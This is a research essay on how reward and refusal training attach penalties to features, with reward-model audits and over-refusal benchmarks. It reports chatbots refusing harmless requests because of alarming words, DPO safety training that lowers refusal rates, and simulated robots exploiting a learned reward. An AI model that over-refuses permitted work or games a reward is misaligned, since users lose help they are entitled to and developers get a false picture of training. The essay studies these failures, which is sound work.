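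*GRAIL* (2026) comes closer to showing that networks associate penalties and rewards with different things. The method uses gradients to estimate which parts of an answer matter most, and gives those parts more of the feedback. The estimates were concentrated in a few places in wrong answers but spread over many steps in correct ones. Using the estimates only for wrong answers gave the highest peak accuracy, 58.86% for Qwen3-4B and 62.04% for Qwen3-8B, while using them only for correct answers did consistently worse.

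The difference most likely comes from the answers themselves. One faulty step can ruin a proof, but a sound proof needs all of its steps, so blame can be assigned to a particular step in a way that credit can't. The symmetry argument requires penalties and rewards to accompany the same inputs, and here they don't. *What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (2026) reports that updates from answers that did worse than expected were closer to the direction of the overall update than updates from answers that did better, with average angles of 28.0° and 40.5° respectively. The same difficulty affects this finding, which could reflect either something about penalties or what bad answers have in common.

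These experiments show that a network's behaviour can change differently after a penalty than after a reward, but they don't establish that it forms selective associations, because none of them paired penalties and rewards with the same two features.

### Mistakes that avoidance protects

A learner that chooses its own actions gets evidence only about the options it tries. Suppose an option pays +1 on 60% of tries and −1 on the other 40%, for an average of +0.2. A cautious learner keeps trying it until its running total falls below zero, then never tries it again. Two fifths of such learners give up after the first try, and two thirds (0.4/0.6) eventually do. If the option instead loses on 60% of tries, every learner eventually gives up, which is the right decision. The only lasting mistake is therefore avoiding a good option, even though the learner gives gains and losses equal weight.

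Denrell and March (2001) named this the hot stove effect in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*. They offered it as an alternative to the usual explanation that people and organizations avoid risk and resist change because of their character or culture. In *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, Denrell extends the argument to learners that still choose an option they think is inferior, but less often, and so collect less evidence about it.

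This concerns options rather than features, but Rich and Gureckis (2015), in *The Attentional Learning Trap and How to Avoid It*, showed how the same process can fix a learner's attention on the wrong feature. They asked 101 people to play a beekeeper who collects honey from hives. The bees differed in four ways, such as the number of legs and whether the body had stripes or spots. Two of these features mattered, and only bees with one combination of the two were dangerous. Harvesting from friendly bees earned 2 cents, a sting cost 10 cents, and avoiding a hive cost nothing.

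If only striped bees with six legs sting, a player may wrongly conclude that all striped bees do. Avoiding all striped bees prevents every sting, so the player has no reason to doubt the rule. But a third of the friendly bees are striped, and the player never finds out that they have honey. Over one round of the 16 kinds of bee, a player using this rule earns 16 cents, while one using the correct rule earns 24.

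Each participant made 64 choices. In half of the conditions, participants got feedback only when they harvested, while in the other half they also learned what harvesting would have produced when they stayed away. In a later test without feedback, those who had learned only from their own harvests chose correctly 71.5% of the time, compared with 81.5% for those who had received full feedback.

The errors were partly systematic. Rich and Gureckis measured how closely each person's choices matched the better-fitting of the two one-feature rules. Someone who follows the correct rule matches a one-feature rule on 75% of choices, while someone who has fallen into the trap matches it on all of them. The average match was 74% with full information and 83% without. The two groups did not differ significantly in points earned, partly because a few people with full information harvested from nearly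 everything.

Rich and Gureckis ran simulations in which they removed one factor at a time. The persistent bias appeared only when attention was selective and feedback depended on the learner's choices. A simulated learner that received equally little feedback, but on randomly chosen trials, did not develop the bias, so it comes from which evidence is missing rather than how much.

*The limits of learning* (Rich and Gureckis, 2018) repeated the finding in a larger series of experiments. People still fell into the trap despite several interventions that should have helped. Only about 20% learned the correct rule, while about 45% settled on a single feature. FORRT's page on attempts to replicate the study, also titled *The limits of learning*, lists two successful replications. In one of them, the effect was 0.46 standard deviations, compared with 0.60 in the original.

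Watching others do better only partly helps trapped learners. In *Decision rule inference limits social escape from learning traps*, Budiono, Hartley and Gureckis (2025) let trapped learners watch a partner who used the correct rule. Most remained trapped, apparently because they had trouble working out the partner's rule. Exploration seems to help more. According to *Children are more exploratory and learn more than adults*, young children try more of the options in a similar task than adults do, and learn its true structure better.

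A chatbot trained with reinforcement learning faces the same problem. Suppose a developer samples eight responses to each prompt, and the chatbot refuses harmless questions about explosives half the time. About 99.6% of the groups of eight will contain at least one answer. If penalties for dangerous answers have made the chatbot answer these harmless questions only once in a thousand tries, just 0.8% of the groups will contain one. With GRPO, a group of eight refusals that all receive the same score produces no feedback. The chatbot could then keep refusing harmless questions that contain the word "explosives", even though the developer would reward a helpful answer.

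A network's choices can also affect how it represents features. *Self-Confirming Superposition Traps in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses a small task in which a network must store three features in two dimensions, so some of them have to share space. The network's actions determine which features occur together, and its representation adapts to those combinations. A worse course of action can then become stable because the representation suits the situations it leads to. This result is mathematical and doesn't depend on penalties, but it shows that a learner's choices can sustain a mistake without any bias in attention.

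Reward models that learn from a fixed set of comparisons avoid the problem, because their scores don't affect their training examples. They can still pass on gaps in those examples if the chatbot that wrote the answers had already stopped producing certain kinds of answer.

### What a pretrained network already links with harm

Before developers penalize a language model for anything, it has read a vast amount of human text in which words such as "bomb" and "poison" often appear near descriptions of harm. One might therefore expect the model to associate a penalty with these words more readily than with "teapot". Whether this bias would be specific to penalties depends largely on what happens to the last layer.

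The symmetry argument also applies when the early layers are pretrained. A developer who turns a language model into a reward model often replaces its last layer with a new one that outputs a score. If the new layer's starting weights are zero or symmetric around zero, a pretrained network is, on average, no more biased towards penalties over rewards than an untrained one. Pretraining may have made harmfulness highly available, just as pretraining on photographs made species more available than colour in Lim and colleagues' experiment with dogs and cats. But the reward model should still learn "harmful answers are good" as quickly as "harmful answers are bad".

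The argument no longer applies when the old last layer stays in place, as it does when a developer trains the chatbot itself. The scores for "Yes", "No" and "I'm sorry" already depend on the prompt, and existing relations between the words can influence a penalty's effect. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, found striking effects of these relations with direct preference optimization, which trains a model to widen the gap between the log probabilities of a preferred and a rejected answer.

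In the simplest experiments, each model trained on a single prompt that asked it to say in one word whether it agreed with a statement. Training OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never" lowered the probability of "No" from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and much of the lost probability went to "Yes". Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes" lowered the probability of "Sure" from 0.98 to 0.39, and "Maybe", "No" and "Never" were among the words that gained. These are the largest falls during training, averaged over ten runs. Training still met its objective each time, because the rejected word fell even further than the preferred one.

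A model with one dimension of meaning shows how this can happen. Suppose "Yes" lies at +1, "No" at −1 and "Never" at −1.5, and that each word's score is its position times the model's internal state. To favour "No" over "Never", training moves the state in the direction of the difference between them, which is −1 − (−1.5) = +0.5. This raises the score of "Yes" by 0.5 and lowers those of "No" and "Never" by 0.5 and 0.75. The gap between "No" and "Never" has widened as intended, but the model has learned to be less negative. (The full calculation also includes changes to the word vectors, which can soften or strengthen the effect.)

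The effect can undo safety training. Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on pairs of responses to unsafe requests, one preferred and one rejected, to make it refuse more often. Its refusal rate on a standard set of such requests instead fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. When both responses in a pair were refusals, training the model against the rejected one could make it less likely to refuse in general. Removing the pairs whose two responses had the most similar internal representations largely prevented the drop, and worked better than adding ordinary training on the preferred responses.

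This is the clearest evidence here that pretraining can shape the effects of a penalty. In an untrained network the positions of the words would be random, so the difference between "No" and "Never" would not tend to point towards "Yes". But the evidence only shows where the probability goes after a penalty on an answer, not that a model ties violent words in a prompt to one kind of penalty and, say, misspelled words to another.

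A pretrained model could have this kind of selective association if its feedback came in a form whose meaning it had learned in pretraining. For example, it might be trained to predict the label "dangerous" for some texts and "careless" for others. It would probably learn to pair text about explosives with "dangerous" and text full of spelling mistakes with "careless" more easily than the reverse. This would be a closer parallel to the rat than a choice between +1 and −1, because both labels are negative and each has its own relations to the features. Replacing the labels with two new outputs whose starting weights come from the same distribution would remove what the model had learned about the label words but keep what it had learned about explosives and spelling. If the bias then disappeared on average, it would have come from the meaning of the feedback rather than the availability of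 the features.

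## Measuring the bias in a neural network

The crossed design from the rat experiments can test whether a pretrained network would associate explosives with "dangerous" more readily than with "careless". The design suits networks better than rats because all four combinations of feature and feedback can start from identical weights, so nothing carries over from one condition to the next, and an experimenter can repeat the test with as many random seeds as the budget allows.

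### A protocol

Suppose feature A is violent vocabulary, feature B is spelling mistakes, and the network reads a text and predicts the feedback the text receives.

1. Collect texts in four groups of equal size: with A only, with B only, with both and with neither. Keep length and other obvious properties similar across the groups.
2. Choose two kinds of feedback, such as −1 and +1, or the labels "dangerous" and "careless". Make them equally large. All other texts get 0, or the same neutral label.
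3. Make four copies of the training set that differ only in the feedback. In two of them, every text with A gets the first or the second kind. In the other two, every text with B does. One feature then predicts the feedback perfectly in each copy, and the other predicts nothing.
4. Train a network on each copy, with the same starting weights and the same order of texts. Repeat with at least 20 random seeds.
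5. Test each network on new texts at regular intervals, and record how many training examples it needed to reach 90% accuracy. Guessing gives 50%.
6. Train further networks on texts that have both features or neither, once with each kind of feedback. Then test them on texts with only A or only B, where the two features point to different answers.
7. Compute the interaction contrast for each seed, and average its logarithm over the seeds so that a few very large ratios don't dominate.

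Reusing the same texts in step 3 matters because matching the overall correlation between the features isn't enough. In *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems*, Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths (2021) found that networks generalized quite differently when trained on datasets in which two features had the same correlation but occurred in different combinations.

Some runs will never reach the criterion. Experimenters often discard these runs, which hides part of the effect if networks fail more often with one pairing than with the others. It is safer to record them as above the limit and use the median.

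In some set-ups the contrast has to be zero. A network with a new output layer that predicts −1 or +1 by squared error should show none on average, because its penalty and reward runs are mirror images, so it is a good check on the code. GRPO can also remove any contrast, because it subtracts each group's average score. Suppose a chatbot gets −1 for a wrong reply and 0 for a right one in the penalty condition, and 0 and +1 in the reward condition. GRPO treats the two conditions identically. An experimenter who wants to learn about penalties has to use a training method in which their sign matters, or compare kinds of feedback that differ by more than a constant.

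### A worked example

The numbers below are invented.

| Examples needed for 90% accuracy | Feature A | Feature B | A's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| With penalties | 50 | 400 | 8-fold |
| With rewards | 200 | 400 | 2-fold |

contrast = (400 / 50) ÷ (400 / 200) = 8 ÷ 2 = 4

The network learns about A eight times as fast as B with penalties and twice as fast with rewards, so only the remaining factor of four is specific to penalties. An experimenter who ran only the first row might attribute the whole eightfold difference to the penalty, while one who ran only the second would expect a penalty to favour A far less than it does. Penalties did not speed up learning about B, so testing A alone with both kinds of feedback would wrongly suggest that penalties simply teach four times as fast.

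This also makes the example fairly good evidence of a selective association, even though A is ahead in both rows. Under the Rescorla-Wagner rule with small learning rates, a cue trained alone needs about 2.3/(α × β) trials to get 90% of the way to its limit. A more effective penalty has a higher β, which would reduce both counts by the same factor and leave their ratio unchanged. For the same reason, ratios of counts are better here than differences.

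The contrast can't show whether penalties help A or rewards hinder it. A third condition, in which the network predicts a label with no good or bad meaning, would help separate the two.

Step 6 can miss a contrast that step 5 detects. If the network divides credit as the Rescorla-Wagner rule does, joint training gives A 0.89 of the penalty and B 0.11, or A 0.67 of the reward and B 0.33. If the experimenter then counts only yes-or-no decisions, with a threshold of 0.5, every text with only A is a yes and every text with only B is a no under either kind of feedback, so the contrast is zero. The experimenter should therefore keep the scores.

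The precision of the estimate depends heavily on the number of seeds. Suppose the contrast averages two doublings (fourfold) and varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 1.5 doublings. The 95% confidence interval then runs from about 2.5-fold to 6.5-fold with 20 seeds, but from about 0.3-fold to 53-fold with three, which is too wide to establish even the direction of the bias.

### Controls

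The first control is to score the network before training. If its output for feature A is already closer to the penalty target, it will learn the penalty sooner than the reward, even without any bias in learning. Suppose A starts at −0.6, the targets are −1 for penalties and +1 for rewards, and the criterion is a score of −0.9 or +0.9. The error must fall from 0.4 to 0.1 with penalties, a factor of 4, and from 1.6 to 0.1 with rewards, a factor of 16. If each example shrinks the error by the same proportion, rewards take twice as many examples. A starting value of −0.8 would produce slightly more than the fourfold difference in the worked example. Counting the examples needed to cover 90% of the distance from the starting value to the target removes this artefact.

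Even an untrained network can favour some features over others. In *Learning Inductive Biases with Simple Neural Networks*, Feinman and Lake (2018) tested whether a network represented a sample as most similar to an object with the same shape, one with the same colour or one with the same texture. A simple network with random weights chose each about equally often (35%, 33% and 32%), but an image network with random weights chose the texture match only 20% of the time. Feinman and Lake then measured how much training data each network needed to choose the shape match in at least 70% of trials, averaging over ten runs for each size of training set. The image network needed six examples of each of eight categories. When colour defined the categories instead, it needed less data to acquire a colour bias. This method is close to step 5, but category names are the only feedback.

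The second control is to swap the labels. Half of the runs should penalize misspelled texts and the other half correctly spelled ones. If the outputs have names, those should be swapped too. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023) shows what can go wrong without this control. Agents trained to reach a yellow line in a maze were then given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. Most strongly preferred the gem, as if they cared more about colour than shape. But when the line was green instead of red, many chose the line.

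The image encodes yellow as a mixture of red and green, so an agent can find a yellow line by looking at only one of these channels. An agent that had learned to use the green channel would pursue a green line as readily as a yellow gem. In a version with black backgrounds, agents' preference between red and green lines accounted for 56% of the variation in their preference between the gem and the red line. Much of the apparent preference for colour over shape was therefore an arbitrary choice of channel.

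Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained over 1,000 agents and found that changing only the random seed could change an agent's preference. In one set of 512, a single agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still navigating competently. An agent heading for the line stepped on an invisible object by accident about 20% of the time, so they counted choosing an object 80% of the time as a full preference. The only reward in training was +10 for reaching the goal, so the experiment did not test what agents associate with penalties.

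The third control is neutral wording, which matters whenever a language model reads the feedback as text. In *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) used the neutral labels "0" and "1". Instead of training the models, they put 16 labelled examples in the prompt, in which two features predicted the label equally well. They then tested the models on 1,200 texts where the features disagreed, and averaged the results over three samples of examples. Two versions of GPT-3 generally followed the sentiment of a review rather than its length, its punctuation or whether it contained the word "food".

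Si and colleagues then replaced the digits with words related to one of the features, such as "short" and "long". For the version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, this raised agreement with the less usual feature from 30.5% to 54.9% on average. Adding examples that settled which feature was meant raised it slightly less, to 51.6%. An experimenter who compares "dangerous" with "careless" should therefore repeat the test with made-up words to see whether the difference remains.

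The fourth control is to use several architectures and several amounts of pretraining, because a contrast found in one model may not hold for its successor. On tasks with pairs of sentences, the original GPT-3 tended to follow shallow features such as shared words, while the instruction-trained version followed the meaning. Similarly, *Learning Which Features Matter*, a 2020 study of the language model RoBERTa, concludes that models can learn helpful inductive biases in pretraining, but only from abundant data.

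### What a conflict test measures

When a network follows the wrong feature in a conflict test, it may have found that feature easier to learn, or it may simply use every feature it has learned. Dasgupta and colleagues separate these with three training sets. In their example from film reviews, the intended feature is sentiment and the spurious one is the word "film". Suppose the test consists of positive reviews that contain "film". The training sets would then be:

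| Training set | Positive reviews | Negative reviews | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue conflict | Never contain "film" | Always contain "film" | 19.7% |
| Zero shot | Never contain "film" | Never contain "film" | 84% |
| Partial exposure | Never contain "film" | Half contain "film" | 30.1% |

In the first set, the word and the sentiment predict the label equally well, and the network followed the word about 80% of the time. Dasgupta and colleagues call the difference from chance, 0.197 − 0.5 ≈ −0.3, feature-level bias.

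In the third set, the word no longer predicts the label perfectly, and sentiment alone is enough to predict it. A learner that looks for the simplest rule would ignore the word and do as well as it did after training on the second set. The network did much worse, so it was classifying new reviews partly by their overall resemblance to the ones it was trained on. Image classifiers trained on photographs of celebrities did the same, even when the two features in a pair were equally easy to learn.

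This distinction matters when a reward model penalizes long, polite answers. Making length less available may not be enough, because a learner that judges by resemblance will keep using length while it still accompanies insults. The method does not account for the kind of feedback, though, because all three training sets use ordinary class labels.

### Shape and texture

The best-known conflict test for networks uses images with the shape of one object and the texture of another. Geirhos and colleagues introduced it in 2018 and found that image classifiers' answers mostly matched the texture, while people's matched the shape. The test has 1,280 images, and its score is the number of answers that match the shape divided by the number that match either the shape or the texture. Two recent papers question how much that score reveals.

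In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out that a network that recognizes 8% of the shapes and 2% of the textures gets the same score as one that recognizes 80% and 20%. The score also changes with the answers the test allows, even when the images and networks stay the same. When standard image networks could choose any label they were trained on, they identified 4% of the shapes and 21% of the textures on average, so shape's share of the two combined was 16%. When they could choose only from the test's own categories, the figures were 20% and 30%, and shape's share rose to 40%.

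Kim and colleagues replaced the mixed images with separate pictures of shapes and textures, which both people and networks recognize more easily, and scored each picture by how high the correct answer ranks among all the labels. The same networks then identified 46% of the shapes and 63% of the textures. This method no longer puts shape and texture in direct conflict, but it shows whether a network ignores a feature or can't recognize it. Anyone running step 6 should likewise report the separate results for A and B as well as the difference.

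In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) removed one feature at a time from images. ResNet-50, a standard classifier, kept 80% of its accuracy when they smoothed away texture, but only 28% when they cut the image into a six-by-six grid and shuffled the pieces, which destroys the shapes of an object's parts. People kept 76% after the same shuffling. With a newer training recipe, ResNet-50 kept 62%, so much of its weakness came from training rather than architecture.

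Burgert and colleagues conclude that these networks rely mainly on local shape. The texture result supports this more clearly than the shuffling result, because shuffling also creates edges that no photograph contains, and these may cause some of the drop in performance. Their distinction between preference and reliance is still useful, since a network may follow texture when it conflicts with shape and yet perform well without texture. Someone auditing a penalty can use the conflict test to find which feature the network prefers, and removal to measure how much it relies on each one.

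### Predicting the winner from how easy a feature is to learn

Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, tried to predict the outcome of such tests for language models. They trained a classifier to detect each feature on its own and calculated the feature's minimum description length, the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who has the texts and the classifier's predictions. This number is small if the classifier becomes accurate after few examples. A feature with a small description length is highly extractable, which is close to what availability means here.

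They then trained models to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, with a spurious feature such as length accompanying correct grammar. They varied the rate of counterexamples, ungrammatical sentences with the spurious feature, from 0% to 50% and recorded the lowest rate at which the model classified sentences almost perfectly. Across 20 pairs of features, models needed fewer counterexamples when the intended feature was easier to extract relative to the spurious one. The rank correlation was −0.82 for BERT and −0.67 for T5, two pretrained language models.

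However, the classifiers that measured extractability could change all of the model's weights. Measuring extractability is therefore more like a short training run on one feature at a time, similar to step 5, than a reading of what the model already represents. It predicts the outcome of a longer training run on both features, which is useful to know but not surprising. Extractability also gives each feature a single number, so in the worked example it could predict A's eightfold advantage or its twofold advantage, but not both.

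In *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023) found a similar pattern with rewards instead of labels. They trained GPT-2 to continue film reviews positively if the prompt had the intended feature and negatively if it didn't. In one task, the intended feature was a rating above 6 out of 10 and the spurious one was the word "review". GPT-2 learned to disregard the word once 5% of the training prompts were counterexamples. When the intended feature depended on counting white space, it took 50%, and even then GPT-2 seems to have learned only to write negative reviews whatever the prompt.

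Cruz and colleagues rescaled all rewards to lie between 0 and 1, so their experiment has no penalties. Rescaling them to lie between −1 and 0 would easily add a condition with penalties. But their training method estimates the average reward and subtracts it, so any difference between the two conditions would probably fade as that estimate improved.

### The full crossed test

A brief search found no study that crosses two features with two kinds of feedback in an artificial network, though one may well exist. The experiment by Si and colleagues has the most similar structure. Label words related to either of the two features made the models rely more on that feature, so the form of the feedback interacted with the feature. But words like "short" and "long" name the feature directly, and neither is a penalty.

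*Associative Emotional Learning in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Leem, Keil and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment closer to the animal ones. The researchers first trained an image network to rate photographs from very unpleasant to very pleasant. They then trained it to predict the ratings of photographs shown next to striped patterns. Stripes tilted at 45° always accompanied unpleasant photographs, and stripes at 135° always accompanied pleasant ones. Afterwards, the network's ratings of the stripes alone had shifted toward those of the photographs they had accompanied.

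Leem and colleagues repeated this with ten random seeds but always used the same pairing, so the experiment can't show whether either pattern is easier to tie to one outcome. Swapping the angles in half of the runs and recording the speed of learning would complete the crossed design. There could be a contrast, because the network keeps the output layer it learned for rating photographs, and that layer may already respond differently to the two patterns. But two tilted patterns are unlikely to produce a large contrast. Features that pretraining has linked to different outcomes, such as a weapon and a spoiled meal, would be a better choice.

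## Checking what reward models and refusal training have tied to penalties

A crossed experiment requires control over training. Someone who downloads a reward model or pays for a chatbot usually has only the finished network, so they must infer from its scores or refusals which features produced them.

If an audit finds that a reward model gives lower scores to answers with exclamation marks, there are at least three possible explanations. Exclamation marks may have been more common in the rejected training answers for unrelated reasons. The raters may have disliked them. Or the raters may have objected to a flippant tone, and the network may have learned to penalize exclamation marks because they were easier to detect. Counting exclamation marks in the training pairs tests the first explanation, and showing people answers that differ only in punctuation tests the second. Testing the third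 requires training a different network on the same pairs. Most audits can find a misplaced penalty but can't explain it, because they inspect only the finished model.

### Scoring every word in the vocabulary

In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) audited reward models without guessing in advance what they might penalize. They tested ten open-source models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, all built on Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. For the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", they had each model score every token in its vocabulary as the answer, about 256,000 tokens for Gemma and 128,000 for Llama 3.

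Two models from the same developer produced very different rankings. The one built on Gemma gave its highest scores to forms of "love" and its lowest to slurs and words about murder, rape and Nazism. The one built on Llama scored "freedom" highest, and its lowest scores went mostly to fragments of computer code. Words for minority groups were near the bottom of both rankings, including "blacks" in the Gemma model's and "homosexuals" in the Llama model's.

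Christian and colleagues suspect that the training data is the cause, because its rejected answers probably mention these groups more often than its preferred ones do. Years earlier, hate-speech classifiers had the same problem, flagging harmless sentences that contained words such as "Muslim" or "mosque" because those words were common in the hateful training examples and rare in the neutral ones. This explanation is still a guess for the reward models, since their developers documented the training data poorly.

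The words may also have scored badly because they are strange answers to the question. The Gemma-based model gave "pathologist" the same score as "blacks" (−9.25), though raters seem unlikely to have penalized responses for mentioning pathologists. Comparing "homosexuals" with "heterosexuals" would control for the strangeness of the answer.

A comparison with human rankings suggests that oddness may not be the full explanation. On the website EloEverything, visitors choose which of two things they rank higher. The site's users ranked "Black people" about 203rd among roughly 7,500 items, while the reward models ranked it 6,591st on average. However, the site's 12,515 users are not a representative sample, and they are not the raters whose judgements trained the models. The comparison therefore can't show whether the gap came from those raters, the choice of training examples or the networks.

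Changing "greatest" to "worst" in the question helps show what a low score means. If a word scored low for "greatest" because the model rated the thing as bad, it should score well as an answer to "What is the worst thing ever?" Many tokens scored badly on both questions. When Christian and colleagues searched for the lowest-scoring pairs of tokens in the Gemma-based model, they found "Jews" for both questions, each time paired with a fragment of code. The model seems to penalize any mention of the group, regardless of what the answer would imply about it. A chatbot trained on such scores might learn to avoid mentioning Jews rather than to insult them.

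The sum and difference of a word's two scores separate these cases. Suppose one word scores −9 as the greatest thing and −8 as the worst, while another scores −9 and +4. The first word has a low sum (−17) and a small difference (−1), so its penalty hardly depends on the question. The second has a large difference (−13), so its penalty comes mostly from its meaning.

The question also affected how finely the models distinguished between words. With "greatest", eight of the ten models were more sensitive to differences among positive words than among negative ones. With "worst", the average pattern reversed, although only five models individually showed the reversal. Christian and colleagues suggest that asking raters which answer is better, instead of which is worse, may leave reward models poor at telling bad answers apart. They didn't test this. Choosing the better of two answers also identifies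 the worse, so the wording would matter only if it changed what raters pay attention to, as it sometimes does when people choose between holidays.

Common words also tended to score higher than rare ones. After Christian and colleagues controlled for how positive each word was, the pattern still held in two models for "best", five for "greatest" and eight for "worst". They suspect the pattern is left over from pretraining, in which a network learns to predict common words.

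### The same preferences, different base models

In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested the learner's contribution directly by training one reward model from Llama and another from Gemma, using the same preference pairs and settings. The Llama-based model ranked words about individual achievement higher than the Gemma-based one did, and words about relationships lower. Since only the base models differed, they must have caused the gap.

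The gap was widest at the first checkpoint and stopped narrowing about a third of the way through training on 77,000 preference pairs. Removing most of it took roughly 100,000 pairs or more, and in an exploratory test with Qwen, a third base model, even 100,000 were not enough. The choice of base model is therefore likely to affect the scores when a developer has few preference pairs.

This could be only a difference in availability. One could test that by retraining both models with the preferred and rejected answers swapped. If availability is the whole explanation, the Llama-based model should then penalize achievement words more than the Gemma-based one does.

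### Before and after the preference data

An audit can also compare a reward model with an earlier version of itself, as *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2024) does with two models from OpenAssistant, an open-source project. The earlier model was trained on three data sets about the quality of answers. The later one was also trained on Anthropic's 160,800 pairs of replies, in which one reply is more helpful or harmless than the other. GPT-4 labelled every reply for 19 features. The developer intended the model to learn two of them, helpfulness and harmlessness, which the paper calls target features. The other 17 were "spoiler" features, such as eloquence and a positive tone.

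Revel and colleagues then fitted the scores with a regression:

score = effect of the prompt + β₁ × feature 1 + β₂ × feature 2 + … + error

Each feature is 1 if the reply has it and 0 if it doesn't, so β is the number of points associated with the feature when the other labelled features stay the same. For harmlessness, β rose from −0.85 before the model was trained on Anthropic's data to 2.09 after. For eloquence, it fell from 1.40 to 0.81. The model already gave a bonus for eloquence before that training, but someone who saw only the finished model might have attributed the bonus to Anthropic's data.

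The finished model still scored the rejected reply higher in 26% of the pairs. Some of these disagreements may be due to the human choices rather than to the features the model learned. Revel and colleagues compared the human choices with GPT-4's labels for helpfulness and harmlessness, in the pairs where those labels favoured one reply. The labels matched the human choice in 86% of the pairs that the reward model got right both before and after training on the new data, but in only 34% of those it got wrong both times. Many of the disputed choices may therefore be mistakes, or reflect preferences that have little to do with harm or helpfulness. GPT-4 and the reward model could also share a bias, so having new raters judge the disputed pairs would be a better check.

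A regression can't show that a feature causes the score to change, so a more direct test used a language model to reword 1% of the pairs while trying to preserve their meaning. Agreement with the human choices fell from 74% to 71%. Only changes in tone had a statistically significant effect. The odds of a new mismatch were 1.13 times as high when the preferred reply became less positive, and 1.12 times as high when the rejected reply became more positive.

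These effects are small, and the labels used to measure them are not very reliable. When Revel and colleagues repeated the labelling with two other language models, the labels for harmlessness mostly agreed, but those for tone and eloquence were sometimes entirely uncorrelated. The harmlessness result is therefore more trustworthy than the results for the spoiler features, the ones an auditor would most want to know about.

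### Features inside the network

Both methods so far depend on features that a person can name or a prompt can isolate. With a sparse autoencoder, researchers instead look for features in a trained network's activations. The autoencoder is a second network that learns to represent each activation pattern as a sum of a few components from a large collection. Researchers then try to work out what each component responds to.

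*Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* applies this to a reward model with about 7 billion parameters, using about 32,000 components for each of six layers. The paper uses a gradient calculation to estimate how much each component affects the score and shortlists 300. It then removes the shortlisted components one at a time and scores the text again, which tests cause and effect more directly than a regression does.

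Components that lowered the score responded to repeated text, the phrase "I don't know" and web addresses. In one case, removing the component for "I don't know" raised a reply's score from 4.79 to 6.02. Replies with made-up web addresses scored lower than an irrelevant fact about Paris did. Removing the five strongest components for web addresses did not close this gap, so those components explain only part of the penalty.

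A commenter then counted both phrases in the training data, which few audits do:

| Phrase | Pairs where only the preferred reply has it | Pairs where only the rejected reply has it | Share rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| "https://" | 199 | 940 | 83% |
| "I don't know" | 165 | 230 | 58% |

If a reward model could use only one of these features, the usual training objective would give it a weight equal to the logarithm of the ratio between its two counts. This gives −ln(940/199) = −1.55 for web addresses and −ln(230/165) = −0.33 for "I don't know". A penalty for web addresses is therefore expected from the data. The change of 1.2 points for "I don't know" looks too large, but it comes from one of the replies that the component affected most. Showing that the network had exaggerated the pattern would require an average over ordinary replies.

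The counts don't show why raters rejected the replies with web addresses. The raters may dislike links, or the links may have been fake. Showing new raters the same reply with a working link, a broken link and no link would help settle this.

Another commenter asked whether simply reading high- and low-scoring replies, and then editing them, would have found the same features. It might well have, but the autoencoder can show when an edit has accidentally changed something else, such as the punctuation at the end of a sentence.

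### Reward models that pass the test and still fail

Developers usually judge a reward model by how often it agrees with human choices on new pairs. This measure can be misleading, as Tien, He and colleagues (2022) showed with simulated robots in *A Study of Causal Confusion in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. They trained reward models on up to 52,326 comparisons between robot movements, then trained robots to maximize the learned reward.

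| Task | Accuracy on new comparisons | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feed a patient | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In the feeding task, every successful movement in the training data approached the patient's face from the front. The reward model learned to favour moving the spoon in that direction instead of bringing it closer to the mouth, so the robot could earn even more reward by moving the spoon behind the patient's head. In the reaching task, the true reward penalized effort at both arm joints, but the learned reward penalized it at one joint and mostly rewarded it at the other.

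Tien and colleagues calculated the preferences from the true reward, so the judges didn't cause the mistake. It was possible because the training data left out movements that would have exposed it, but the network also had to favor the wrong feature. Removing irrelevant inputs, such as joint speeds, greatly improved the robot that reached for a target. When the preferences contained errors, adding more preferences made the robots worse, even as accuracy on new comparisons rose from 98.5% to 99.5%.

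The spurious weights were often small. The reaching robot learned to spin because the reward increased slightly with the speed of its joints, and the robot could increase that speed greatly. If a distance has a weight of −1 and can change by 2 units, while a speed has a weight of 0.01 and can change by 500, the speed can change the reward by 5 points and the distance by only 2. An auditor should multiply a feature's weight by how much a model in training could change that feature. Later audits of language models mostly measure only the weight.

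### Refusals of harmless requests

Developers also train chatbots to refuse harmful requests, but the chatbots can learn to respond to alarming words instead of actual harm. XSTest, a 2023 benchmark, includes 250 harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process, alongside harmful ones with similar wording. OR-Bench applies the same idea to a much larger set of harmless requests, and its most difficult ones make up OR-Bench-Hard.

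These tests show whether a chatbot refuses because of a word or because of the harm, but only if harmful requests without alarming words are also included. The following rates are invented:

| Refused | Alarming word | No alarming word |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | 98% | 60% |
| Harmless request | 30% | 1% |

Harm raises the refusal rate by 63.5 percentage points, averaged over both columns. The alarming word raises it by 33.5 points, averaged over both rows. Because of this effect, the chatbot refuses many harmless requests that contain the word and answers many harmful ones that don't.

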